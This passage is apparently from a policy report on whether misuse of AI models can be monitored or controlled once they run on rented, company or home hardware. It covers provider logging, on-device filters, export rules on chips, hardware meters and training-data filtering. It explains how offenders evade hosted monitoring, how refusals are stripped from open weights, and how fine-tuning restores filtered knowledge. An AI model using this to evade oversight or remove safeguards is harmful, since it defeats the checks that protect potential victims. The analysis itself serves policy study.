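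Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had chosen a different approach. In its Private Safety Processing, software has to read the text to look for patterns across related requests, but OpenAI's staff do not read it. The text stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that the customer holds. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer receives the details, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

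The two companies' policies have since moved closer together. Anthropic temporarily lets some businesses use its Fable models without data retention, and is introducing its own system that can keep monitoring data in the customer's cloud. OpenAI reserves the right to retain and review flagged content from particular customers to investigate or prevent severe risks. Both arrangements depend on requests passing through the provider's service, so neither can be used to monitor someone who has the weights.

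### Which steps survive elsewhere

The table follows the same steps in six settings. The rented server, company server and private machine are assumed to run open-weight models.

| Step | Developer's own service | Third-party host | Rented server | Company server | Model built into a device | Private machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account identity | Yes | Yes, at the host | Paying customer only | Employer can identify staff | Varies | No |
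| Logs of prompts and answers | Usually | Host decides | Customer decides | Employer decides | None kept by Google's system or sent to Microsoft; unclear for Apple | User decides |
| Checks on prompt and answer | Yes | Host decides | Customer decides | Employer decides | Yes | User decides |
| Patterns across sessions | Usually | Host decides | Computing use only | Employer decides | Little or none | No |
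| Human review | Of some flagged content | Host decides | Not of prompts | Employer decides | Unlikely | No |
| Suspension | Yes | Yes | Provider can stop the server | Employer can remove access | Partly | No |
| Reporting to police | Yes | Possible | Payment and server records | Possible | Little to report | No |
| Withdrawal of the model | Yes | From that host only | No | From that company only | Yes | No |

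When a third party hosts a model, monitoring depends largely on whether the weights are public. Anthropic can make Amazon retain prompts because Amazon needs Anthropic's permission to offer Claude. Hosts can also add their own checks, as Google does by running a separate child-abuse classifier on images that its cloud customers send to Anthropic's models. But the developer of an open-weight model has little control over the companies that host it, so a customer can look for the one with the fewest checks. Attackers who use DeepSeek's models through outside providers may already be doing this.

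The company renting out a server has its billing records but normally doesn't read the prompts. It can still shut the server down. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, notes that large cloud providers can disable machines, revoke login credentials and block network traffic. Those options often don't exist on small, cheap rented servers.

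A company that runs a model on its own server can do every monitoring step itself. This works against an employee who misuses the model, but not when the company's managers are the ones misusing it. The company also can't compare its logs with other companies' logs to find an attack spread across many accounts, whereas OpenAI can compare activity across its own customers.

On a private machine, the user decides whether to keep a log or run a filter. Even the refusals a developer trains into downloadable weights can be removed.

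### The models built into phones and computers

Apple, Google and Microsoft all supply small models that run on the user's device. The companies keep more control over these local models than they would over a model file somebody had downloaded.

On Android, apps reach Google's model through a system service called AICore. Google's *Gemini Nano* describes safety filters on both the input and the output. AICore handles each request separately and keeps no record of the input or output afterwards. It has no direct internet access and downloads new versions of the model through another component. Under this design, Google can change the model on people's phones but has no history of prompts to search for misuse.

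Microsoft also receives neither the prompts nor the answers from Phi Silica, the model built into Windows. By default, a filter screens for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. App developers can adjust how strict the filter is, but it always blocks the content Microsoft rates as most harmful. It has no category for fraud or hacking, so it would probably allow a polite email imitating a bank.

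Microsoft controls app developers more closely than users. Developers need an unlock token from Microsoft before their apps can use the model. Microsoft recommends that they build in a switch to disable the model quickly. It also advises them to track how often the filter is triggered, but not to log prompts without informed consent. A developer who follows this advice might notice a rise in blocked requests without knowing what anyone had asked.

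Apple's terms for Apple Intelligence allow it to investigate misuse and to restrict or end a person's access. Apple may consider the volume, frequency and patterns of use, among other things, when deciding whether use is unreasonable. The terms cover Apple's AI features in general and don't specify what a device logs, so they are not evidence that Apple examines prompts that stay on an iPhone.

Apple also requires developers to follow its acceptable-use rules and maintain "reasonable guardrails", according to the contract language in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples*. Apple (2025) applies the same acceptable-use rules to adapters, small add-ons that specialise its model for a task. In the Apple forum thread *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*, a developer quotes a notice forbidding people to use Apple's models from their own programs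 unless Apple expressly permits it. These rules give Apple grounds to act against an app, but Apple first has to learn of the misuse.

These protections help ordinary users, including children, but they do little to stop a determined offender, who can ignore the built-in model and download a more capable one to the same computer.

### Twenty controls, fifteen of them in use

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy is the broadest assessment of what a regulator could require once a model is running. It covers twenty controls, of which six monitor use, seven verify claims about what a system did, and seven restrict what it can do.

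| Readiness | Controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| In commercial use | 15 | Account identity, token counts, output filters, rate limits, suspension |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Proof from secure hardware of which model ran |
| Five to ten years away | 2 | Mathematical proof that a given model produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Energy accounting for each request |

A control belongs in the top row if at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology. This is a weak standard, because companies built many of these systems for billing or managing capacity. A regulator would still need assurance that they worked against someone trying to evade them.

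Ansari started with 27 candidates and kept those that had support in both the academic literature and providers' documents and that differed enough from the others. He rated readiness from the documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, choosing the more cautious category when in doubt. An engineer then rated seven randomly chosen controls without seeing his ratings. They agreed on five and differed by one step on two. Ansari measured the agreement with weighted kappa:

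κ = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Disagreement here is the average squared difference between ratings. It is 2/7, or 0.29, compared with 1.10 if the same ratings were paired at random, so κ is 0.74. That is fairly good agreement, but with only seven controls, κ is sensitive to a single rating. If the two had agreed on one more control, it would have been 0.87. Unweighted κ, which counts all disagreements equally, is only 0.53.

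The evidence has other weaknesses. Ansari searched the provider documents for keywords rather than reading them in full, and the Amazon material came from a single guide of about 4,800 pages. Nobody independently checked his ratings of how well the controls withstand different adversaries. The finding that most of these tools exist is more reliable than any exact count of them.

The main limit for this topic is that all the readiness ratings assume a commercial provider. Ansari treats models on consumer hardware as a gap in coverage and does not rate them separately. He considers cloud platforms and model marketplaces the strongest place to apply controls, with ten of the twenty controls as main levers, but all ten become ineffective when a model runs on the customer's own hardware. His fallback is to apply controls through the chips.

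Many of the fifteen controls can still run on a home computer. A local program can count tokens, filter answers, display the model's reasoning or confine an agent to one folder. Careful users have good reasons to want these controls, especially when an agent can delete their files. But the owner can turn them off, so they don't reliably limit what the owner does.

### What local use leaves behind

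A person who runs a model privately may still leave traces elsewhere. The website that supplied the weights can record a network address and perhaps an account. This is weak evidence, because downloading a popular model is ordinary behaviour and people can pass the file on without using the site again. Payment records can also be weak evidence, since buying a gaming card reveals almost nothing. Paying for hundreds of web addresses that resemble a bank's is much more suspicious, whether a person or a model wrote the phishing emails.

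Using the model offline produces no network traffic. Once an agent acts online, its internet provider can see which addresses it contacts, and the systems it contacts can record its login attempts and commands. The NCSC found agents easy to detect for this reason. Victims' logs and mailboxes can show what an attacker did, but rarely which model he used or what he asked it. If the police identify and seize the attacker's computer, they may find the model file and any saved chats.

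Some owners expose their models to the internet by mistake. Ollama, a program that runs models on personal computers, accepts connections only from the same machine by default, but changing one setting opens it to everyone. In a 293-day search published in January 2026, SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 such machines in 130 countries. China had just over 30% of them, according to The Hacker News (2026).

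The survey shows how people configure models they run themselves. Of the model formats it recorded, 72% were 4-bit, a compressed format. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. About 48% of hosts advertised that their model could use tools, meaning it could call other programs. At least 201 openly used an "uncensored" configuration. The scan did not collect people's conversations with the models, so it can't show how many hosts anyone misused.

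The SentinelLABS study also can't show how common local models are. It misses the machines of careful owners, and many of the machines it found were not in homes. Under one classification, 32% of the hosts (about 56,000) were on telecom and residential networks. Under another, 56% (about 98,000) were on fixed-line networks, which include home internet providers. Some of these machines were presumably in offices. The researchers saw 36% of all hosts only once, and they could not identify the network type for 16 to 19%.

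Strangers can also use exposed machines. An attacker can use someone else's computer to write phishing emails while the owner pays for the electricity. Between October 2025 and January 2026, decoy AI servers run by the security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026). Analysts thought most of this was reconnaissance. Decoys could also capture prompts from people looking for free, unmonitored models, giving investigators some evidence about a group that providers never see.

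### Hosted monitoring leaks too

Some offenders can already escape monitoring on hosted services, which makes local use matter less. Google's threat reports describe criminals who steal accounts or buy access from resellers. The provider may then have the wrong name for the user, and one account may contain many people's requests.

Resold access weakens the other steps less. The provider still receives every prompt, so it can run its classifiers, keep logs and close the account. Each closure costs the reseller money and interrupts its customers' access. Spreading requests over many accounts makes patterns harder to find, but OpenAI and Anthropic are building systems to look for them. A person who runs a model locally sends the provider no prompts and has no account to close.

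Monitoring is weakest against skilled users, even when no resellers are involved. Ansari judges 13 of his 20 controls adequate against a user with few resources, 6 against one with moderate resources, and 3 against a state-level user. These counts don't measure the share of offenders that providers catch, but they suggest that a state-level group gains relatively little by moving to a private machine, since it could already avoid most controls. A casual fraudster gains more, because hosted monitoring had a better chance of stopping him.

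### The value of private use

People can have good reasons to want a model that nobody monitors. A lawyer may need to summarise a client's confession, and a company may not want its unpublished research on another company's servers. OpenAI acknowledges that requirements to retain sensitive content conflict with many organisations' security obligations. Contracts and encryption can reduce that conflict, but users who run a model offline don't have to send the material to anyone.

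Monitoring may also inhibit free expression. Novelists, historians and people living under repressive governments have legitimate reasons to ask about violence, drugs and illegal political groups. OpenAI recognises in its own safety policy that people discuss violence in fictional, political and personal contexts. But people could decide not to ask if they know that a stranger may read the conversation or a government may later demand it. With a local model, they can think through a dangerous subject in private, much as they can with a book.

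Automated checks also flag harmless conversations, and when misuse is rare, these false alarms can greatly outnumber the harmful conversations caught. Suppose 1 in 100,000 conversations is seriously harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. In 10 million conversations, it would catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. These rates are invented, but even a very accurate system would produce a similar imbalance.

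Monitoring by hosted services already intrudes on privacy to some extent, but their users can choose another provider. Requiring monitoring software on every private computer would be far more intrusive. Ansari compares monitoring individual prompts to communications surveillance, and notes that it is unresolved whether privacy law permits monitoring as detailed as enforcement would need. The case against such a requirement is strong even for someone who gives privacy little weight, because an offender could evade it by running the same weights in a program without the scanner, while honest users would still have their private conversations scanned.

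### Whether local use defeats monitoring

How much usage can be monitored depends on who controls the machine. Monitoring is still possible when a third party hosts an open-weight model, because the host could carry out nearly every step that OpenAI does. Where it doesn't, a law could require it to, at least in countries willing to enforce one. Running the model on a rented server prevents monitoring of what people ask, but investigators who trace an attack to the server can often find out who paid for it and have it shut down.

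When a company runs a model on its own server, only the employer can monitor its use. This is adequate for most workplaces but useless if the business itself is criminal. Models built into devices such as phones keep their filters, but nobody searches their usage for patterns. That loss is probably acceptable for small models, since a model on a phone adds little to what an offender could do with a better model from elsewhere.

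Providers cannot monitor a model that runs on a user's own machine. How much this matters depends on the type of misuse. People who commit fraud or break into networks have to interact with other people's systems, where banks, email companies and victims may notice them. Someone who only wants advice on making a biological weapon can get it from a local model without contacting anyone, and the first sign others could notice may be an attempt to buy materials.

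## Whether hardware controls can reach inference at home and at scale

When people run models on their own hardware, no provider handles their prompts, but a government could still try to regulate the chips. It could restrict sales of fast graphics cards, make manufacturers build in limits, or require a way to verify each card's location. The United States has restricted exports of gaming cards, and Nvidia once built a limit into gaming cards to deter cryptocurrency miners. Both measures show how hard it would be to control people running language models at home through their hardware, though neither was designed for that purpose.

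### Export rules and the fastest gaming cards

US export rules rate a chip's arithmetic by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The original rules, from October 2022, applied only to chips that combined a high TPP with very fast links to other chips. Gaming cards have slow links, so they were exempt. In October 2023 the government dropped the link-speed condition and required a licence to export any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China. This included Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, which has a TPP of about 5,300.

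Nvidia responded with slower versions for China. SlashGear's *Why The RTX 5090 Gaming GPU Is Banned In China* describes the RTX 4090D, which had fewer processing cores, and the RTX 5090D, which did less AI arithmetic than the RTX 5090 sold elsewhere. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D under a 'full sales ban' in China* reported that new US restrictions had stopped sales of the 5090D. Peddie's *Second best not good enough says China* explains that Nvidia replaced it in August 2025 with the RTX 5090D V2, which has 24 GB of memory instead of 32.

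China then stopped granting import permits for the V2 in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports*. Chinese companies had been installing the card in large numbers for AI work because they could not get data-centre chips, and the government wanted them to buy Chinese chips instead. The ban also affects hobbyists who run open models at home, Asia Times reports, but they do not seem to have been the reason for it.

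The American rules were not aimed at hobbyists either. In *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* (2024), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, studied whether Chinese organisations could build supercomputers from gaming cards. It estimated that a well-funded buyer could collect hundreds of thousands of cards, or even millions, within ten years. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and offered three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. That many cards could reproduce GPT-4 quickly, but would not be enough to keep up with the most advanced models. Better enforcement could cut the number of cards to about a third.

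IAPS nevertheless advised keeping the distinction between gaming and data-centre chips for now, because chip designers could find ways around any purely technical definition. Under the rules it described, even the fastest gaming cards could qualify for a licence exception if the maker had not designed or marketed them for data centres. IAPS also predicted that demand for gaming cards would depend on China's own chip production. China's import ban fits that prediction, although the government has not published its reasons.

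The newest American rule targets scale even more clearly. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of remote computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that linked data centres count together towards the limit. That limit equals about 760 Nvidia H200 data-centre chips or 1,790 RTX 5090 gaming cards.

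None of these rules stops an American or a European from buying an RTX 5090 in a shop. Price is a bigger obstacle. The card alone cost about $6,730 in November 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *GPU Prices Rose 6% in November* (2026), and graphics card prices overall had risen 44% since July.

### Why arithmetic is the wrong thing to limit

When a model writes for one person, its speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, which TPP doesn't include. The table compares six Nvidia products, with TPP calculated from Nvidia's published speeds. The last column shows the maximum speed at which each could generate text with the 17.77 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B, without a drafter.

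| Product | TPP | Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Ceiling (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 6,700 | 32 GB | 1,792 | 101 |
| RTX 5090D | 4,750 | 32 GB | 1,792 | 101 |
| RTX 5090D V2 | 4,750 | 24 GB | 1,344 | 76 |
| DGX Spark | At most 4,000 | 128 GB | 273 | 15 |
| H100 (data centre) | 15,800 | 80 GB | 3,350 | 189 |
| H20 (data centre, for China) | 2,400 | 96 GB | 4,000 | 225 |

The 5090D does 29% less arithmetic than the RTX 5090, but someone using it to generate text would notice almost no difference except a slower start on long prompts. The 5090D V2 generates text more slowly because it has a quarter less memory bandwidth. It has as many cores as the RTX 5090, according to DLCompare's *Nvidia's RTX 5090D V2 launches in China with reduced specs*, and Qwen3.8-27B still fits in its memory.

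The same problem affected data-centre chips. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the American arithmetic limit, and its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's. *The H20 Problem*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, reports that the H20 is 20% faster than the banned H100 at inference, which almost exactly matches its advantage in memory bandwidth. Arithmetic speed matters more to a company that serves many customers at once, so a limit on TPP restricts large-scale inference somewhat more effectively than home use.

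The US government has also started to use memory bandwidth in its export rules. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) in January allows case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. Both limits are more than three times the RTX 5090's figures. To keep a model like Qwen3.8-27B off home computers, regulators would have to cap memory below about 18 GB. Many ordinary Macs and gaming PCs already have more than that, and people need the memory for games and video editing. Smaller models would still run under such a cap.

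### Nvidia's attempt to stop cryptocurrency mining

A manufacturer could instead make a card slow down when it detects a particular kind of work. Nvidia tried this in 2021, when people were buying so many of its cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum that gamers could not get them. Mining repeated one fixed calculation, which made 64 reads from scattered places in a file of several gigabytes each time. Its speed, like that of text generation, depended mostly on memory bandwidth.

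Nvidia built the RTX 3060, released in February 2021, to recognise Ethereum mining and halve its speed. The chip, its built-in software and the driver on the computer checked one another, so that altering the driver alone would not remove the limit. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver without the limit. It closed that gap in the cards it sold from May under the label "Lite Hash Rate". By the end of the summer, mining programs could reach about 70% of full speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limit no longer served a purpose.

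The limit lasted about 15 months against miners, who earned money for every extra calculation. Home users of language models have less to gain, but most would not have to break anything themselves. Once one skilled person published a workaround, everyone else could download it, as the miners did.

Inference would also be harder to recognise than mining. Ethereum mining used one algorithm, while language models differ in design and programmers can rearrange their calculations. Games now use neural networks too, such as the one in Nvidia's DLSS software that sharpens the picture, so a card that slowed down whenever it ran a neural network would spoil the games people bought it for. Slowing a model down would not prevent its use either. At half speed, an RTX 5090 running Qwen3.8-27B would still generate about 40 tokens a second, several times faster than most people read.

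Other built-in limits may hold up better than this one, which Nvidia had little reason to spend heavily on because miners were paying customers. A cap on all arithmetic works without detecting what the chip is being used for, and a manufacturer can enforce it by permanently disabling part of the chip. IAPS notes that Nvidia has artificially limited the AI performance of some gaming cards, which encourages companies to buy its more expensive products. But as the RTX 5090D shows, a cap on arithmetic barely affects a single user generating text.

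### Location checks, meters and off-switches

More ambitious proposals would build a control into every new chip. Ansari reviewed twenty hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and rated how close each was to use. Location checks are among the nearer ones. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

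A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that a chip is at most 1,500 km from the server that contacted it. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. These location checks could expose a shipment smuggled to another country. They would not show what a card in somebody's house was computing, and a card that is offline cannot reply.

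A meter with an off-switch would go further. In one design, small security circuits spread across the chip hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new licence signed by an authority. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use 400 million, or 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Another design would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed. Nobody has built a working prototype of such a meter. Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have it.

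It would be hard to set a useful allowance for a meter on a home computer. Writing a 200-word email with Qwen3.8-27B takes about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations, and an RTX 5090 can do roughly 10¹⁴ ordinary graphics operations a second. If the meter counted both alike, an allowance that covered three hours of a game using the card fully would also cover about 75,000 emails, and the meter's readings would not show whether those emails were fraudulent.

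The owner of a home computer also has unsupervised physical access to its chip. Ansari argues that protection against tampering need not be perfect, because inspectors could find the damage later, much as nuclear inspectors check seals. That works for a data centre that has agreed to inspections, but few people would accept government inspections of their gaming PCs. Ansari says inference controls are almost absent from the research on hardware governance. He mentions secure areas in phone-type chips as a possible basis for monitoring inference on personal devices, though such areas have often had security flaws.

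*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that can check or restrict what the chip does. Aarne and Petrie think an international agreement could probably exempt consumer gaming cards, provided that no one could collect enough of them for a large cluster. They accept that criminals could use such cards for inference and fine-tuning, but expect little harm because criminals would be unlikely to get the weights of powerful models.

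This last assumption is the weak point, because developers already publish the weights of powerful models, although the strongest are still too large for a home computer. Aarne and Petrie conclude that even if small amounts of computing power became dangerous, restricting new cards would achieve little, because governments could not recall the old ones and would have to rely on police and intelligence agencies.

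The old cards would stay in use for a long time. If owners retired, for illustration, 15% of the remaining cards each year and every replacement had an off-switch, 44% of the original cards would still be in use after five years and 20% after ten. A determined offender would need just one old card. As a cheaper partial measure, Aarne and Petrie suggest encouraging manufacturers to make more consumer chips like those in games consoles, which do not easily run arbitrary software. This would restrict many honest users as well.

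American legislators have concentrated on exports. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad. Its supporters say it covers only data-centre chips, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. But the bill as introduced identified chips by their export classification, which the fastest gaming cards can share, so their exemption would depend on the exact wording. Either way, the bill would not affect cards sold to American households.

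### How many capable machines people already own

Any rule for new devices would not cover the very large number that people already own. Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues estimate in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* that Americans own 70 to 80 million computers with AI hardware. They count about 40 million Macs with Apple's own chips, 20 to 25 million PCs with Nvidia RTX graphics and 10 to 15 million other PCs with AI processors. The estimate excludes phones and tablets. Nvidia says there are over 100 million RTX computers worldwide.

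The Stanford researchers calculate that using these machines would add 30 to 40% to the country's capacity for inference. They assume 70 million computers that each do 150 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and 14 million data-centre chips that each do 2,000 trillion:

(70 million × 150) ÷ (14 million × 2,000) = 0.375

This estimate compares arithmetic and, like TPP, leaves out memory bandwidth. If the average home computer had a memory bandwidth of 150 GB a second, roughly that of an M5 laptop, the home machines would have about 22% of the bandwidth of 14 million H100s. Even that overstates their share of inference capacity, because data centres gain much more from batching. The estimate also assumes that every computer is switched on and available, and most have too little memory for a model like Qwen3.8-27B. It is better read as an upper limit on what home machines could contribute than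 as a forecast.

The number of machines matters more for control than their combined speed. Even if only 1% of American computers could run a 27-billion-parameter model, that would be at least 700,000 machines. A regulator would have to find or replace nearly all of them to keep such a model from determined offenders.

Some governments may not want to restrict home computers. Dunnmon and colleagues regard these machines as a national advantage over China because they need no new data centres or power lines. They recommend tax breaks for companies that move inference onto customers' devices, and privacy rules that encourage it. Following that advice would reduce the number of requests that providers monitor.

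### Which work still needs a data centre

These obstacles apply to a single machine, but much of what people fear from AI requires far more hardware, as a comparison with one RTX 5090 shows.

| Job | Share one RTX 5090 can do | Hardware for the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| Run Qwen3.8-27B for one person | All of it | One card |
| Run 1,000 long agent tasks at once with that model | 2 tasks | 500 cards, or 32 H200s |
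| Hold one copy of Kimi K3 at 4 bits | 1/44 of the weights | 44 cards, or two servers with eight H200s each |
| Repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B | 24,000 years of work | Up to 16,000 H100s, as Meta used |

The agent figures assume tasks of 110,000 tokens each, and an RTX 5090 can hold two of these tasks at once. At 8 bits per number, the attention state for each task takes 3.6 GB, so an H200, with 141 GB of memory, has room for about 32. The 500 gaming cards needed to hold a thousand tasks would cost $3.4 million and draw nearly 290 kilowatts, about as much as 240 average American homes. Four servers with eight H200s each could hold the same number of tasks, although each agent would write at about half the speed.

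Training a frontier model is still easy to distinguish from anything a person does at home. So is serving a very large model to the public, which requires many copies of a model too large to fit on any gaming card. Compute governance can still reach both activities, and with them the strongest models available to attackers.

A thousand agents running a small model are hard to reach with hardware controls. The 32 H200s they run on have a combined TPP of about 500,000, only 4% of the limit in the new American export rule, so a customer could run about 24,000 such agents before reaching it. The four servers would also fit in an ordinary office, so looking for unusual power use would not reveal them. The practical control is at the point of rental. Ansari considers identity checks on cloud customers achievable in the near term, but warns that a customer could split the work among several providers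 or countries. Checks on large customers alone would miss someone who rents eight chips from each of four companies.

### Pooling home machines

People could also try to avoid data centres by combining home computers. How well this works depends on how much data the machines have to exchange.

Training a model across many machines requires them to exchange a lot of data to keep their copies of the weights consistent. Ansari reports that startups have nonetheless trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. One project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. A model of that size would fit on a home computer, so distributed training could eventually supply local models without a single large data centre. Aarne and Petrie still think training a frontier model across large numbers of home computers is unlikely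 ever to be feasible.

Running one large model across many homes is possible but slow. Suppose 44 people each load one part of Kimi K3 onto an RTX 5090. Every new token has to pass through all 44 computers in order. If each step over the internet takes 20 milliseconds, the network alone adds almost 0.9 seconds per token, or about 73 minutes for a 5,000-token answer. In 2022, the open-source project Petals ran a 176-billion-parameter model on gaming cards at a similar speed, about one token a second. The 44 people could raise their total output by working on many conversations at once, but each user would still wait, and one person switching off a computer could interrupt everyone.

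Separate agents are much better suited to pooling. Five hundred owners of RTX 5090s could each run two agents with Qwen3.8-27B, and the machines would only need to exchange short instructions and results. A criminal who could not recruit that many owners might take over other people's computers. If 1% of the 175,108 exposed machines in the SentinelLABS survey had hardware like an RTX 5090 and were online at the same time, they could run about 3,500 long tasks at once. The 1% is a guess, and the models already installed on these machines are mostly smaller than Qwen3.8-27B.

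Export rules and limits on data centres would not affect a pool of ordinary computers that people bought legally. The police could still target the server that hands out the tasks, as they do with networks of hijacked computers today, and owners might notice their graphics cards running at full power all night.

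## Controls that act before release or outside the model

A government that can't monitor the chip or the user can still act before a developer publishes the weights. It can regulate the websites that distribute models and punish people for possessing certain ones. It can also act later, when an offender needs something from a DNA supplier or a bank, or needs access to somebody else's computer.

### Testing, delay and refusal

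A developer can test a model before publishing its weights and still decide not to release them. OpenAI's researchers retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might and judged the model safe enough to release. Z.ai's tests of GLM-5.3 gave more worrying results, and the company delayed releasing the weights but did not withhold them.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Paying customers could already use the model on Z.ai's servers, and selected security partners had access in controlled environments. On 28 August the company announced that the weights were available. Li Zixuan, who heads Z.ai, confirmed that the company had added two weeks of safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cybersecurity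 skills, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian company noze, dates the weight files to 25 August, so the real delay may have been 11 days.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model's hacking skill "developed faster than we expected" during the later stages of training. According to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but it also became much better at exploiting them. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of this improvement came from further training. Developers therefore need to repeat their safety tests after a large round of further training, even if the base model hasn't changed.

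The delay gave defenders a little time. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai disclosed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel. But a delay only postpones misuse, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights after release. The model's safeguards also seem to have been weak despite the extra two weeks, since Fasano and colleagues got past them with simple techniques in September. Stronger refusals would not have helped for long, because anyone with the weights can remove them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that removing them from GLM-5.3 costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

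Keeping a model's weights private is more effective. OpenAI and Anthropic do this with their best hacking models and require organisations to register before using them. Unless someone steals the weights, offenders cannot run those models at home for any purpose.

But an offender can wait for another developer to publish something similar. Suppose eight developers reach the same capability level, and each independently has a 25% chance of publishing its weights. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. Real developers influence one another, so their decisions are not independent, but an agreement to withhold weights would still have to include nearly all of them. Competitors can also use a closed model to catch up. The House committee cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their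 abilities.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer who wants to publish a model can try to make it less dangerous in ways that are hard to undo. Refusals are easy to undo because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. Earlier attempts to make safeguards permanent failed after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained without text about a dangerous subject would be harder to misuse.

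The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on all the text, and for the others they first removed documents related to biological threats. A program searched each document for terms from a list that another language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. It flagged any document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training set.

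The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document. In another version, a small classifier rechecked the documents flagged in the data for the final stage of training and returned nearly half of them because they were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, so the added computation is not much of an obstacle.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge and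 common-sense reasoning showed no noticeable loss.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models largely withstood 10,000 steps of this, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards had withstood. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. An attack requires 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, by the rule of six operations per weight per token. A gaming card sustaining 5 × 10¹³ operations a second could do that in about three days, so a determined person could run the attack and could probably continue it for longer.

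O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training text would be the harder part. Creating the WMDP datasets cost more than $200,000, and text about real weapons would probably require rarer expertise. They leave open how well a cheaper, less careful collection would work.

The main weakness of filtering is that a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstracts. Circuit breaking, a second safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented the models from using the abstracts. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

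This weakness matters more when a user needs help combining forty papers than when one document contains the whole answer, because the user could simply read that document. The experiment did not test whether its models could help combine documents. Those models were also far weaker than Qwen3.8-27B and had no training in conversation or agent work.

Filtering is therefore most promising against novices seeking advice on biological weapons, who may not know which documents to look for. It would do little about fraud, because a model that can write a polite business letter can also write a phishing email. Hacking would also be hard to filter out, because it relies so much on ordinary programming. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Filtering also affects only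 new models, and people can keep using older, unfiltered ones.

### Hosting sites, licences and the European rules

Most people download published model weights from a few websites, above all Hugging Face. These sites can require users to log in and accept conditions before downloading, and they can delete models that break their rules. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked access to GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a message board notorious for racist abuse. These measures make openly harmful models harder for casual users to find. They do little to stop people from misusing a general-purpose model, because the site's operators have no reason to remove it and can't see what happens after the download.

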